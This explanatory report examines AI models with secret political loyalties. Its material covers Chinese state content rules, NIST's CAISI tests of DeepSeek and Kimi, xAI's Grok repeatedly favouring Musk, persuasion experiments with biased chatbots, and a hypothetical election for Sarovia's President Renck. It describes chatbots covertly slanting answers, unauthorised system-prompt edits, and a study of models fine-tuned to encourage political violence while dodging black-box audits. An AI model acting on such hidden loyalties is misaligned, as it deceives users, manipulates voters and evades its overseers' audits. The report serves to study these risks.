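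China's regulators require developers to inspect their models regularly for backdoors, which are hidden behaviours that a particular input sets off, and to deal with any they find. They thus expect companies to look for unauthorised loyalties in models whose political limits the state has set.

Anyone can read the government's rules, but a chatbot's users may know nothing about them. The standard requires a service to disclose its limitations, a summary of its models and algorithms, and its use of personal information, but not to list the subjects it handles under political rules.

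### What CAISI found in Chinese models

The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), has tested several Chinese models. In September 2025 it compared three DeepSeek models with four American ones: OpenAI's GPT-5, GPT-5-mini and gpt-oss, and Anthropic's Opus 4. NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks* reports that DeepSeek's models repeated four times as many inaccurate and misleading Communist Party narratives as the American models did. The test consisted of 190 open-ended questions on Chinese history, politics and foreign relations, according to Daily Security Review's *NIST Flags DeepSeek Adoption Over Security, Censorship and Cost Concerns*.

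Such answers could have been rare or common. The ratio would be four if the American models repeated a narrative in 2 answers out of 100 and DeepSeek's models in 8, or if the figures were 20 and 80. A ratio of four does imply that the American models repeated some narratives, which fits what Waight and colleagues found about Chinese news in those models' training data.

In November 2025 CAISI tested Kimi K2 Thinking, a model from the Beijing company Moonshot AI, and this time it published a score. The evaluators had a list of Communist Party talking points for each question, and the score is the average percentage of them that the model's answer agreed with. NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of Kimi K2 Thinking* reports that the model scored about 26% in Chinese, roughly the same as an earlier DeepSeek model, and 7% in English. Its scores in Spanish and Arabic were minimal. CAISI had added questions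 and talking points since September, so these scores aren't comparable with the earlier ones.

NIST calls this a measure of censorship, but it counts agreement with talking points. A model that left out an embarrassing fact without repeating a talking point would seem to score well. The same model might also have scored differently on a different list of talking points.

CAISI is part of the US Commerce Department, which openly presents China as a rival. In the announcement of the DeepSeek results, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick called them an evaluation of "American vs. adversary AI" and said that relying on foreign AI is dangerous. The White House's AI Action Plan had directed CAISI to evaluate Chinese models and look for malign foreign influence in them. This is a reason to check the results against other people's and to consider what CAISI chose to test. Its political tests covered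 Chinese narratives but no American ones.

CAISI has also published results that do not suit that purpose. It described Kimi K2 Thinking as relatively uncensored in English, the language most of its American customers would use. NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek V4 Pro* (May 2026) found the Chinese model cheaper to run than a comparable American one on five of seven benchmarks, but it covered only ability and cost. NIST's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), produced with Britain's AI Security Institute and published two months later, dealt with hacking. CAISI's figures on political content therefore describe models from 2025.

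### Tests by others, and a disagreement about language

Testers outside the American government have also found a strong slant in DeepSeek-R1. For *Analysis of LLM Bias (Chinese Propaganda & Anti-US Sentiment) in DeepSeek-R1*, Huang, Lin and colleagues (2025) wrote 1,200 questions based on Chinese-language news, with the original context removed. They put each question to DeepSeek-R1 and OpenAI's o3-mini-high in simplified Chinese, traditional Chinese and English, then rated the 7,200 answers for Chinese state propaganda and hostility to the United States. DeepSeek's answers contained more of both. The slant was strongest in simplified Chinese, the script used in mainland China, and almost absent in English.

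Other tests did not find that asking in English helps much. Lin and Sadeghi (2025), in *Chinese AI Models Register a 60 Percent Fail Rate in NewsGuard Audit*, tested five leading Chinese chatbots on false claims that Beijing promotes. The chatbots failed to give accurate information 60% of the time, and they readily repeated the claims in both English and Mandarin. NewsGuard's examples include the statement that Taiwan is part of China, which is more a disputed claim about sovereignty than a factual error, so the percentage mixes two kinds of failure. *Controlling information in the age of AI* reports a test of DeepSeek, Baidu's Ernie and Alibaba's Qwen with more than 100 prompts on about 30 topics. Questions in English, French and Japanese produced almost the same results as questions in Mandarin.

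The choice of questions probably explains part of this disagreement. Huang and colleagues drew theirs from the news in general, whereas the NewsGuard audit asked about subjects on which Beijing has a fixed position. This should matter because the Chinese standard requires the test questions to cover every language that a service supports, so a developer has to make the model's answers acceptable in English too, at least on the subjects that the regulator tests. On other subjects, the answers would depend more on the pretraining text, which differs between languages. Extra filters may also matter, because a company can run them in its own app but they are missing when a tester downloads the model. Putting the same questions to both versions would show how much the filters add.

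In *Controlling information in the age of AI*, DeepSeek refused to answer most often and said clearly that it was refusing. Ernie and Qwen gave longer, more detailed answers that were sometimes embellished or completely misleading. A reader would probably find these answers more helpful but would end up worse informed.

Some of the slant appears on subjects outside China. CEPA, a Washington think tank, describes an Estonian report in which DeepSeek answered a question about the killings at Bucha, a Ukrainian town that Russian troops occupied in 2022. The model vaguely acknowledged international concern and added, without being asked, that China had consistently supported peace and dialogue. A Policy Genome study put seven questions about Russia's war in Ukraine to six models. DeepSeek's answers in English and Ukrainian were largely accurate, but several of its Russian answers endorsed the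 Kremlin's claims. The remark about China's support for peace looks like a product of training to suit Beijing. The errors in Russian could instead come from pretraining, because much of the available Russian text comes from media that the Kremlin controls.

### Can others remove the slant?

Many Chinese companies let anyone download their models, so a bank in Stockholm or a newspaper in Nairobi can build a product on one. The product's customers may never learn which model it runs on.

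*Guided Intelligence* is a report by the Swedish Psychological Defence Agency, which counters foreign influence operations for the Swedish government. In its tests, the agency found that developers who built on Chinese models struggled to remove the embedded "information guidance". The Chinese Communist Party uses this term for steering public opinion by selecting and shaping content, which goes beyond blocking what it dislikes. The agency concludes that people in the European Union could plausibly encounter Chinese government narratives through such models.

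In July 2026, the American company CTGT got a more hopeful result, first reported in Semafor's *Censorship in Chinese AI models can be undone, new research shows*. CTGT trained a new model on text generated by DeepSeek V4 Flash, a method called distillation. When asked about the detention camps for Uyghurs, DeepSeek's model answered that there was no evidence of them, but the new model answered that evidence shows the Chinese state held Uyghurs in "internment-type facilities".

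The Swedish and American results can both be right. A developer who adapts a downloaded model starts with all of its parameters, including whatever the model learned in training about Xinjiang or Taiwan. A distilled model learns from the text it is shown, and text about pricing bonds may contain very little of the teacher's politics. CTGT's researchers claim only that distilled models do not always follow the original's censorship. The company has a commercial interest in the question because it builds customised models for financial firms, though it says the models it sells do not use Chinese ones.

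### A chatbot trained on Xi Jinping Thought

In May 2024 the Financial Times reported that China's internet regulator had introduced a model trained on "Xi Jinping Thought", the president's official political doctrine, and other approved literature. A research institute under the regulator was the first to use it, and the public did not have access.

This is the most direct method on record of promoting a leader. It is also among the least deceptive, because its users know what to expect, as they do with Sarovia's labelled party chatbot. But if a company later trained an ordinary chatbot on the model's answers, the label would not protect anyone, because the answers would not include it.

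### Grok and its owner

Musk owns xAI and X, the social network where Grok answers questions in public. On four occasions between February and November 2025, Grok gave answers that favoured Musk's interests or followed his opinions, and each time people outside xAI discovered it.

The first concerned which sources Grok used. In February 2025, users of X asked Grok 3 who spread the most disinformation on the network and told it to show its instructions. The Decoder (2025) reported that the system prompt included an instruction to ignore sources saying that Musk or Donald Trump spread misinformation when searching the web. Even with that instruction, Grok called Musk a "notable contender", according to Euronews (2025), whose fact-checkers confirmed that the instruction was later gone. Grok then named Musk without hedging, which is evidence that the instruction had made its earlier answer less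 direct.

Igor Babuschkin, a co-founder of xAI, confirmed the change on 23 February. Fortune (2025) quotes him as saying that an employee had made it without asking anyone for confirmation, thinking it would help. He added that the employee had come from OpenAI and had not fully absorbed xAI's culture. The company reversed the change after users reported it. Windows Central reported that Babuschkin also said xAI deliberately leaves its system prompts unprotected so that users can see what it asks of Grok. That policy helped users find the instruction, but they had to think of asking for it, and most people who use a chatbot do not ask for its instructions.

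On 14 May 2025, Grok's account on X began to answer questions on unrelated subjects, such as baseball, with remarks about "white genocide" in South Africa, the claim that white South Africans, especially farmers, are victims of an organised campaign. Musk, who was born there, had often made similar claims. xAI said the next day that somebody had changed the bot's prompt without authorisation to make it give a specific response on a political topic, which broke company policy. It did not name the person. It promised to publish Grok's system prompts, review changes before they took effect and monitor the bot around the clock. The instruction was easy to notice because it affected answers to unrelated questions. If it had affected only questions about South Africa, readers might have taken the answers for Grok's ordinary opinion.

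Publishing Grok's instructions made the next change easier to follow. Czopek (2025) reported for the fact-checking site PolitiFact that xAI updated the public instructions over the 4 July weekend to tell Grok not to shy away from politically incorrect claims. Within days, Grok was posting antisemitic remarks and praise of Hitler. The posts promoted no government or living leader, but they show the limits of publishing a prompt, because hardly anyone who read the new instruction could have predicted them.

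xAI released Grok 4 the same week, on 9 July, and users who asked for its opinion on contested subjects could watch it search X for Musk's posts before answering. The programmer Simon Willison reproduced this by asking which side it supported in the conflict between Israel and the Palestinians. He found no instruction in the system prompt to consult Musk, and thought the behaviour was probably unintended. xAI said the model reasoned that an AI has no opinions of its own and, because xAI had made it, looked up what the company or Musk had said in order to agree with them. The company then changed the prompt to tell Grok to form its views independently.

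*AIs with Secret Loyalties are a Serious but Addressable Threat* cites this case as a reason to take secret loyalties seriously. If xAI's account is right, however, the favouritism was unintended and came from the combination of the model's training and its search tool.

In November 2025, shortly after the release of Grok 4.1, Grok began to flatter its owner, Elon Musk. Users posted answers that rated him fitter than the basketball player LeBron James and predicted he would beat the boxer Mike Tyson in a fight. Many of the replies later disappeared from X. Musk said that people had manipulated Grok with adversarial prompts, meaning questions worded to provoke absurd answers. Some of the questions were leading, and leading questions can produce absurd praise. Asking the same questions about another billionaire would test his explanation, but it would not show which stage introduced the praise.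 xAI has not published an account that settles that question.

### Comparing the cases

| Case | Did someone intend it? | Could users know? | Stage | Noticed by outsiders |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| China's content rules | Yes, the government | The rules are public, but many foreign users won't know them | Pretraining data and fine-tuning | Published in advance |
| Xi Jinping Thought model | Yes | Yes, from its stated purpose | Training data | Reported soon after its introduction |
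| Grok, February 2025 | Yes, an employee, according to xAI | Only by asking for the instructions | System prompt | Within days |
| Grok, May 2025 | Yes, an unnamed person, according to xAI | Not until the bot misfired | System prompt | The same day |
| Grok 4, July 2025 | No, according to xAI | Yes, if they read the displayed searches | Training and search tool | Within about two days |
| Grok, November 2025 | Musk denied it | Only from the answers | Unknown | Within days |

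There is no publicly proven case of a widely used model being covertly trained to promote a leader. The February instruction comes closest in intent and secrecy, because someone deliberately used it to shield Musk and a sitting president without telling users. But it was a line in a system prompt, which xAI could delete in minutes, and there is no public evidence that either man asked for it. Chinese models do have a political slant that their developers deliberately trained into them, although the state has published its demands, and tests have shown only that the models align with the government's positions in general, not that there is a secret arrangement to promote one leader.

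The column on intent depends heavily on the companies' own accounts. Outsiders can read a published prompt, but only xAI has the logs that would show who changed it and at whose request. Both times xAI admitted a deliberate change, it attributed the change to an individual acting alone. That may well be true, but a company hiding an order from above would say the same.

The quick discovery of these cases does not show that subtler changes would be caught. Outsiders caught Grok within days because the faults were crude, the answers appeared in public, and many people enjoy testing Musk's chatbot. The table can also include only cases that were discovered. If a chatbot that answers each user privately were instructed to describe one minister's failures a little more gently, it would not produce a reply as strange as Grok's about baseball, and nobody would have a reason to ask for the prompt.

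## Can a biased chatbot change opinions and votes?

If a chatbot described one minister's failures a little more gently than another's, it would matter politically only if readers came to think better of the favored minister. Researchers have studied this influence in two kinds of experiment. In one, people learn about a subject or write something with an assistant that the researchers have biased without telling them. In the other, researchers instruct a model to persuade people of a position and measure how far their opinions move. The persuasion experiments have larger samples and more precise results, but the hidden-bias experiments are closer to covert promotion.

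### Assistants with a hidden bias

Fisher, Feng and colleagues (2024) ran the most direct test, reported in *Biased LLMs can Influence Political Decision-Making*. They recruited 299 Americans, about half Democrats and half Republicans, and had each talk to one of three versions of OpenAI's GPT-3.5. Hidden instructions sent with every message made one version liberal and another conservative, and the third was neutral.

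Participants first learned about obscure political subjects, such as covenant marriage, a form of marriage that is harder to dissolve. They rated their support on a seven-point scale before and after the conversation. About 80% opened with a question like "What is covenant marriage?", much as they would have used a search engine. On subjects that conservatives usually favour, Democrats who used the conservative model became more supportive than Democrats who used the neutral one, and people from both parties who used the liberal model became less supportive. Fisher and colleagues report these shifts as regression coefficients instead of points on the scale. The coefficient for Democrats who used the conservative model was 0.98, meaning that the odds of a more conservative shift were about 2.7 times as high as with the neutral model.

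Republicans who used the conservative model supported conservative ideas no more than Republicans who used the neutral model, probably because they already agreed with those ideas. On topics that liberals favour, the liberal model had no extra effect because the neutral model also moved both parties in a liberal direction. The effect of a bias is therefore harder to measure, because the baseline model can have its own slant.

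Participants then played a mayor who had to divide money between education, welfare, public safety and services for veterans. They proposed a division, discussed it with the model and decided again. On average, Democrats who used the conservative model moved 5.7 percentage points of the budget out of education and 2.7 out of welfare, and added 5.5 for veterans and 3.0 for public safety. Republicans who used the liberal model took 6.6 points from public safety and added 5.0 for education and 3.4 for welfare. In this task, 48% of participants asked the model for its opinion, compared with about 6% in the first task.

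All three models used much the same persuasion techniques, such as appeals to values and to authority, but emphasised different aspects of the subject. The conservative model focused on citizens' safety and veterans' sacrifices, while the liberal one focused on fairness and vulnerable residents. A model that promotes a leader could work in the same way, for example by dwelling on a new motorway and saying little about an unfavourable court ruling.

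Fisher and colleagues measured opinions only right after the conversation, so they did not test how long the shifts lasted. They also used only one model, which is now old, and one set of instructions.

In *A Crowdsourced Study of ChatBot Influence in Value-Driven Decision Making Scenarios* (Wise, Zhou and colleagues, 2025), 336 people decided whether to change American defence spending. Those who talked to a chatbot that framed the question in terms of particular values changed their budgets significantly more than those who talked to a neutral one, even though the first chatbot showed no open partisan bias and gave no false information.

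A writing assistant can influence the views of people who never ask it a question. In *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views*, Jakesch, Bhat and colleagues (2023) had 1,506 people write a post on whether social media is good for society. Some received suggestions from an assistant configured to argue one side. 500 independent judges confirmed that the suggestions affected the posts. The suggestions also affected the writers' answers to a later survey about their own views.

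Sterling Williams-Ceci of Cornell University and colleagues followed this up with two experiments on 2,582 people, who wrote about contested issues such as the death penalty while a program offered to complete their sentences. They did so partly because Gmail, Google Docs and social media already offer such suggestions, according to PsyPost's *AI autocomplete suggestions covertly change how users think about important topics*. The participants' attitudes moved towards the program's position, both in what they wrote and in a survey afterwards. Scientific American reports that opinions also moved among people who used none of the suggested text. The abstract of the preprint, *Bias in AI Autocomplete Suggestions Leads to Attitude Shift on Societal Issues*, reports that most participants noticed neither the bias nor its influence on them, and that the information in the suggestions does not fully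 explain the effect.

Unintended bias can also change opinions. Researchers at Yale tested the summaries that popular chatbots write in response to simple questions about historical events. Yale University's *AI's hidden bias* (2026) reports that these summaries influenced readers' social and political opinions although nobody had asked the chatbots to persuade. *Relying on AI chatbots for historical facts can influence your political beliefs* (Dolan, 2026) adds that this happened even when the summaries were factually accurate. The slant that Waight and colleagues traced to government news could therefore affect opinions without further effort by the government.

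None of these assistants favoured a politician, and some of the subjects were ones that few people had thought about. Prior knowledge of a subject seems to give some protection. In *AI-Supported Information Seeking*, a preregistered experiment on ranked-choice voting, where voters list candidates in order of preference, biased answers from an AI search tool strongly affected attitudes, but less so among people who had already come across the voting system. A president whom voters have watched for six years is far more familiar than ranked-choice voting, so these results may overstate how much a chatbot could help her. They may apply better to a minister or local candidate whom few people know.

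### Models instructed to persuade

The experiments that involve politicians use the second design. In *Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues* (*Nature*, December 2025), Lin, Czarnek and colleagues instructed chatbots to argue for one of the two leading candidates in recent national elections in the United States, Canada and Poland. In the American experiment, more than 2,000 people talked to a chatbot that favoured either Kamala Harris or Donald Trump. Bailey and Torres (2025) report in *AI Chatbots Are Reshaping Political Persuasion* that after about six minutes, the chatbot for Harris had moved likely Trump voters 3.9 points towards her on a 100-point scale. Science News' *Chatbots spewing facts, and falsehoods, can sway voters* reports that participants moved towards their less preferred candidate in all three countries.

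The chatbots relied mainly on factual claims, some of them wrong. Those that argued for right-leaning politicians made more inaccurate claims than those that argued for left-leaning ones, according to The Spokesman-Review. The researchers checked accuracy with an AI fact-checking tool, which could itself be biased. In *AI chatbots can persuade voters*, a commentary in the same journal, Vargiu and Nai (2025) also treat the difference as a concern. The difference implies that two operators who give the same honest-sounding instruction for rival candidates may get campaigns that differ in accuracy.

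On the same day, *Science* published a much larger study of policy opinions, *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025). In it, 76,977 British adults talked to one of 19 models about one of 707 political issues and rated their agreement with a statement from 0 to 100. The average effect, measured as the difference between participants whom a model tried to persuade and a control group, was 9.4 points. A conversation moved people further than a 200-word message written by the same model, by 41% for GPT-4o and 52% for GPT-4.5. A month later, between 36% and 42% of GPT-4o's effect remained.

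Telling the model about the person it was talking to helped little, adding 0.43 points on average and never more than one. The evidence on personalisation is mixed, however. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (2026) cites a 2024 study by Matz and colleagues in which messages that AI tailored to people's psychological profiles were significantly more persuasive. In the British experiments, the most effective rhetorical strategy was telling the model to provide facts and evidence. This produced an effect of 10.6 points, compared with 8.3 when the model was simply told to be persuasive.

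That instruction also made the most persuasive models less accurate. For a version of GPT-4o from March 2025, the share of accurate claims fell from 78% to 62%. The errors seem to be a by-product of making so many claims. When Hackenburg and colleagues told one model to use invented information, it made more false claims but was no more persuasive. A covert promoter would therefore gain little by lying, and a fact-checker would find it harder to object to true statements chosen to favour one side.

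Further training made a small, publicly downloadable model about as persuasive as a version of GPT-4o, so a party or government that wants a persuasive model does not necessarily need a leading AI company's cooperation.

A second team with several of the same members, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), then compared AI with skilled human persuaders in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*. The four experiments had 6,923 participants, who held text conversations about British policy issues and, in the last experiment, a charity. The human persuaders included professional canvassers and debaters who had reached at least the semi-finals of a major international competition. The AI persuaders were models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI. The table gives the shift in agreement compared with people who had chatted to an AI about a non-political topic.

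| Persuader | Shift on a 100-point scale |
|---|---|
| Ordinary members of the public | 4.7 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 |
| Top performers in an online persuasion tournament | 7.2 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 |
| The debaters who returned for about eight hours of coaching | 9.7 |
| AI held to human message length and speed | About 9.7 |
| AI without those limits | About 13 to 14 |

The AI wrote about 294 words per reply and answered in under a second, while the human debaters wrote 54 and took a minute and a half. Unrestricted, it made about 37 checkable claims per conversation, compared with 12 when the researchers held it to human length and speed. The number of claims predicted how persuasive each type of persuader was better than the number of accurate claims did. Participants' impression that their partner had made things up was almost unrelated to how much of what it said was wrong.

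AI also raised more money than human canvassers. Participants could give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Compared with the control conversation, the AI raised donations by 21.3 pence per person, while canvassers from a firm that had raised money for the same charity raised them by 6.6 pence.

In September 2026 the researchers went back to the participants, and 2,782 of them rated their policy views again, five to ten months after the conversation. Among this group, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect from 7.3 points to 0.4, which is indistinguishable from zero. The effect on donations was also gone after about four and a half months.

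### Which design resembles covert promotion?

A user who encounters covert promotion has asked for help and does not know that the assistant favours anybody. Participants in the hidden-bias experiments were in that position, but those in the election experiments knew that the AI would try to persuade them (Nature Asia, 2025). In the 2026 experiments, the researchers did not tell participants whether their partner was a human or an AI, but the partner openly argued for one side.

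The persuasion experiments measure how far a few minutes of text can move people when a model is made as persuasive as possible, what makes the text effective, and how quickly the effect fades. They don't measure how far people move when the model has to stay inconspicuous. A chatbot that answered a question about pensions with 37 claims in the president's favour would soon be noticed. We are only partly justified in treating the persuasion results as an upper limit for covert promotion, because people who expect an argument can prepare to resist it, while people who think they are reading a neutral summary have no reason to. A covert promoter may also reach the same person every week for years.

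Another limitation of the large British study is that Hackenburg and colleagues removed topics that referred directly to individual people from their longer list of issues. Its effect sizes therefore describe opinions on matters like taxes and transport, which may be easier to change than feelings about a politician. The 3.9-point effect for Harris was much smaller than the 9.4-point average on policies, but the two studies used different questions and took place in different countries, which could also explain the difference.

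The hidden-bias experiments are also limited because the bias was often crude. In Fisher and colleagues' experiment, 54% of the people who had a biased model recognised the bias. An employee who wanted to help a president for years would presumably use a subtler bias. None of these experiments combined a hidden bias with a real leader and then measured opinions weeks later. Researchers have ethical reasons for avoiding that combination, and Fisher and colleagues deliberately chose fairly neutral topics and told participants about the bias afterwards.

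Some evidence suggests that a leader who covertly used a chatbot would gain more by sowing doubt among her opponents than by encouraging her supporters. In *AI Weakens, But Does Not Strengthen, Political Attitudes*, a two-stage experiment with 1,968 people, GPT-4 could make people less certain of their political attitudes but not more certain. The result for Republicans who had no room to move further right also supports this.

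### Do warnings and labels help?

The evidence on whether warnings protect people is discouraging. In *Bias in AI Autocomplete Suggestions Leads to Attitude Shift on Societal Issues*, Williams-Ceci and colleagues told some participants before they wrote, and others afterwards, that the AI's suggestions might be biased. Neither warning reduced the suggestions' influence. In the election experiments, people knew that the AI was trying to persuade them, and their views still shifted.

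Labelling text as AI-generated does no better. Hackenburg and colleagues considered whether people might start to dismiss arguments they recognise as machine-made, and judged the evidence for this weak so far. They cite an experiment by Gallegos and colleagues (2026), in which such labels did not make messages less persuasive. This makes sense if people are responding to the facts in a message, since a fact seems no less relevant when a machine supplies it.

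Fisher and colleagues also found that participants who noticed the bias unaided were swayed about as much as those who did not. However, the study did not randomly assign people to notice it, and the groups were so small that it could have missed a moderate difference. People who said they knew more about AI than most seemed to be swayed less, but this result was clear in only one comparison, for Democrats on conservative topics.

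These warnings told people only in general terms that text might be biased, that an AI wrote it, or that the AI was meant to persuade them. A notice that the assistant has instructions to favour President Renck would give readers something more specific to do, such as looking up her opponent's account of the same event. The tests above do not settle whether readers would do it.

Disclosure is useful even if it doesn't change how any reader responds, because journalists, rival parties and regulators can act on a published instruction, and users can choose another product.

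### From points to votes

An effect of 3.9 points on a 100-point scale does not mean that 3.9% of people change their vote. Someone whose rating of a candidate rises from 20 to 24 still votes against her. The conversation changes the result only if it changes which candidate people prefer, and most of the people whose preference could easily change are undecided.

Suppose that ten million Sarovians vote, and that without any interference President Renck would lose to her challenger by 12,000 votes. A widely used chatbot secretly favours her. Let 20% of voters ask it about the election, and let 10% of those be undecided, which gives 200,000 people. Left alone, they would split evenly. Straight after the conversation, 60% of them intend to vote for Renck, an effect of 10 points. By election day 40% of that effect remains, about what the British study found after a month. The number of votes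 that change hands is the product of these figures:

10,000,000 × 0.20 × 0.10 × 0.10 × 0.40 = 8,000

Each of these votes adds one to Renck's total and takes one from her challenger's, so the margin changes by 16,000 and she wins by 4,000. The other rows of the table each change only one assumption.

| Assumption | Votes that switch | Change in margin | Result for Renck |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting case | 8,000 | 16,000 | Wins by 4,000 |
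| The chatbot reaches 5% of voters | 2,000 | 4,000 | Loses by 8,000 |
| 5% of its users are undecided | 4,000 | 8,000 | Loses by 4,000 |
| People ask on the eve of the election, and nothing fades | 20,000 | 40,000 | Wins by 28,000 |
| People ask half a year earlier, and 15% remains | 3,000 | 6,000 | Loses by 6,000 |
| The immediate effect is 2 points | 1,600 | 3,200 | Loses by 8,800 |

Because the factors multiply, halving any of them halves the result. A fairly large effect in an experiment can therefore disappear in an election where few people use the chatbot or few are undecided. Timing matters as much as persuasiveness, and a chatbot has an advantage over a single message because people can consult it again in the final week before the vote.

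The calculation leaves out the 1.8 million users who had already decided. If one in a thousand of them switched to Renck and stayed with her, she would gain another 1,800 votes. The calculation also leaves out turnout. A discouraged supporter of the challenger who stays home changes the margin by one vote, half as much as one who switches to Renck.

The starting case also depends on an extremely close race, in which Renck trailed by 0.12% of the votes. If she had trailed by two percentage points, or 200,000 votes, the effect would have had to be more than twelve times as large to change the result. Most national elections are not close enough for a chatbot with these properties to decide, but some are, and so are many contests for a single seat.

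### How much would survive outside a survey?

Sceptics doubt that the experiments resemble everyday life. Online platforms paid the participants, who spent an average of 9 minutes reading political arguments in the 2025 British study and a median of 14 minutes in the 2026 policy experiments. Few people do that in their free time. Hackenburg and colleagues acknowledge that the long, fact-heavy conversations that persuade best may be the hardest to bring about in the real world.

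Research on ordinary campaigning also gives reason for caution. Coppock, Hill and Vavreck (2020) analysed 59 randomised experiments on political advertisements and found small effects regardless of the context, message, sender or receiver. Among studies of AI, *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI* (Argyle, Busby and colleagues, 2025) found that neither tailoring a message to the reader nor making it interactive was clearly more persuasive than one generic message. However, the very large British study did find a clear advantage for conversation, so the sceptics' evidence on that point now looks weaker.

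Two findings count against the explanation that participants only told the researchers what they seemed to want to hear. Some of the effect remained at the follow-up, and Hackenburg and colleagues argue that people have little reason to keep up such a pretence for months. However, the remaining effect was small, with a plausible range from 0.4 to 3.3 points, and they had not preregistered the follow-up. Participants also gave up real money in the donations, though only part of a pound.

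Getting people's attention is a serious obstacle for persuasion campaigns but a smaller one for covert promotion. A campaign has to get people to talk to its chatbot, whereas users already bring their questions to a general assistant. In the hidden-bias experiment by Fisher and colleagues, participants exchanged five messages on average, mostly to find out what something was. The experiment required at least three, but someone who wants to know what a new pension law does will often send that many.

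Exposure may also matter more than how persuasive each message is. Hackenburg and colleagues cite work by Tappin, one of their co-authors, arguing that pieces of content differ far more in how many people see them than in how persuasive they are. This is a problem for most campaigners, since even a very persuasive chatbot has no effect if nobody uses it, but it gives an advantage to anyone who can bias an assistant that millions of people already use.

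Older media offer a rough comparison. Fisher and colleagues mention an estimate by DellaVigna and Kaplan that the introduction of Fox News in 1996 persuaded between 3% and 8% of its viewers to vote Republican. Viewers watched it day after day, and it was one channel among several. The comparison is imperfect because viewers could learn which side the channel was on, but it shows that a steady slant in a regular news source can have larger effects than a single advertisement. The experiments have hardly tested this, since the longest of them returned to people after a few conversations at most. Nobody knows whether small shifts from repeated use add up or fade.

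The size of the effect also depends on what the chatbot replaces. A Sarovian who would otherwise have read the ministry's website loses little by asking a chatbot that favours Renck, and may even learn about the court ruling from it. The loss is greater for someone who has given up an independent newspaper because the chatbot is quicker, since the newspaper's reporting would have corrected the chatbot's answers.

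## What harm could secret promotion of a leader do beyond changing opinions?

A model that secretly promotes a leader can do harm without changing anyone's opinion of her. It might leave a fact out of a government briefing, do worse work for her opponents, or encourage somebody to attack them. How bad the harm can get depends largely on what people let the model do. A model that only writes text can damage the public record, but it would need access to files, software or weapons to cause the harms that worry researchers most. Researchers have observed milder versions of some of these harms in ordinary chatbots and produced others in experiments, and the rest are predictions.

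### A distorted public record

Journalists, teachers and civil servants all inform the public about a country's leaders, and they normally make different mistakes. If one reporter leaves out President Renck's postponed elections and another mentions them but gets the date wrong, someone who reads both still learns that the elections were postponed. If they all take their background from one chatbot, they begin to make the same mistakes, and comparing their accounts reveals less.

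Suppose ten Sarovian newspapers each publish a profile of Renck, and each has an independent 20% chance of omitting the court ruling against her. The chance that all ten omit it is 0.2^10, or about one in ten million. If all ten instead copy their background from the same chatbot answer, which has a 20% chance of omitting the ruling, the chance that no newspaper mentions it is one in five. Real reporters are not fully independent, but they also don't all copy from one source, so the true figure lies somewhere in between. The example shows why a modest bias in a shared source can do more damage than larger biases in separate ones.

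The omission can also outlast the chatbot. Later writers cite the profiles, encyclopaedia editors cite those writers, and developers collect all of it to pretrain new models. *AI Integrity* (Banerjee and Aarne, 2026), a study of how to protect AI systems from secret or unauthorised changes, describes a more direct route. Companies increasingly train new models on text that older models wrote, so a compromised model could pass its loyalty on to the next one. This doesn't always happen. The model that CTGT trained on DeepSeek's text did not repeat DeepSeek's denial about the Uyghur camps.

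A model can do this kind of harm with only text and many users. Banerjee and Aarne ask readers to imagine every American citizen and government employee relying on one model that subtly favours the Chinese Communist Party. Waight and colleagues measured real slants, but nobody has traced one through newspapers and reference works to its effect on what a country remembers.

### Unequal help for supporters and opponents

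People ask chatbots to write leaflets, check election rules, translate speeches and apply for permits. A model that favoured Renck could do this work slightly better for her supporters than for her opponents. It would need some sign of which side a user was on, which a request for an opposition leaflet would provide.

Suppose a model that secretly favors Renck makes a serious error, such as giving a wrong deadline, in 5% of its answers to her campaign and 8% of its answers to her challenger's. A volunteer for the challenger who makes 50 requests will get about four bad answers instead of two or three, and will probably blame the technology. Over 1,000 requests from each campaign, the challenger's gets about 80 bad answers and Renck's gets about 50. An investigator would need roughly that many comparable requests from each side to have a good chance of showing that the difference was not luck,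 and each campaign sees only its own answers. Some of these errors directly lose votes, because a supporter who receives the wrong registration date may be unable to vote, however firm her opinions are.

In the Oversight Board's tests, some models wrote protest flyers against Donald Trump but refused to write them against Xi Jinping. Nothing in the tests suggests that anyone trained those models to help Xi. A user who gets a refusal can turn to another chatbot, but a user who is secretly given a poor flyer may print it without noticing. Secretly giving worse help is therefore more harmful than refusing, although the case for this concern rests on reasoning from what models can already do.

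### Encouragement of violence

The clearest laboratory example concerns political violence. *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits* (2026) describes models fine-tuned to encourage users with extreme views to act on them when doing so would benefit a particular politician.

The experiment examined what a model writes, and the persuasion studies measured opinions and small donations, so we don't know from either whether a reader would act on the model's text. But a chatbot has to sway thousands of undecided voters to change even a close election, whereas one person can carry out an attack. That person may mention the idea only in a private conversation with a chatbot. A well-behaved chatbot would discourage him or refuse to help, but a loyal one could do neither, and it would need no access beyond the conversation.

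### Biased advice inside government and the armed forces

Officials already use these systems often. Banerjee and Aarne cite a survey in which 64% of American federal employees used AI daily or several times a week. They also report that the potential value of the Defense Department's AI contracts rose from $269 million to $4.3 billion in the year to August 2023. According to *a research agenda for secret loyalties*, models from leading companies now serve millions of military personnel on classified networks and help choose targets in operations.

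Bias in a model's advice is hard to find later because the advice passes through many people. For example, a model might summarise 200 reports from Sarovia's provinces and leave out three that describe food shortages. An analyst turns the summary into a two-page briefing, and an adviser reduces the briefing to a paragraph for the minister. Neither has read the original reports, so neither can tell that anything is missing. A model that can also rank job applicants or decide which complaints an inspector reads first could help Renck without mentioning her.

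Banerjee and Aarne's examples would benefit a foreign enemy. For instance, analysts might rely on a model that consistently underestimates another country's strength, or an autonomous weapon might fail to attack certain targets. They present these as possibilities and report no cases. Some experimental evidence does exist for bias towards a superior inside an organisation. The models in *Loyalty Capture* tilted their business advice towards the chief executive's bonus without being told to. A ministry's model likewise has plenty of information about who is in charge.

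Secret promotion could also harm the leader. Officials who fear a president already hold back bad news, and a model that did the same would leave her with one fewer source that could contradict them. She might not learn of food shortages until people riot.

### Foreign leverage over another country's systems

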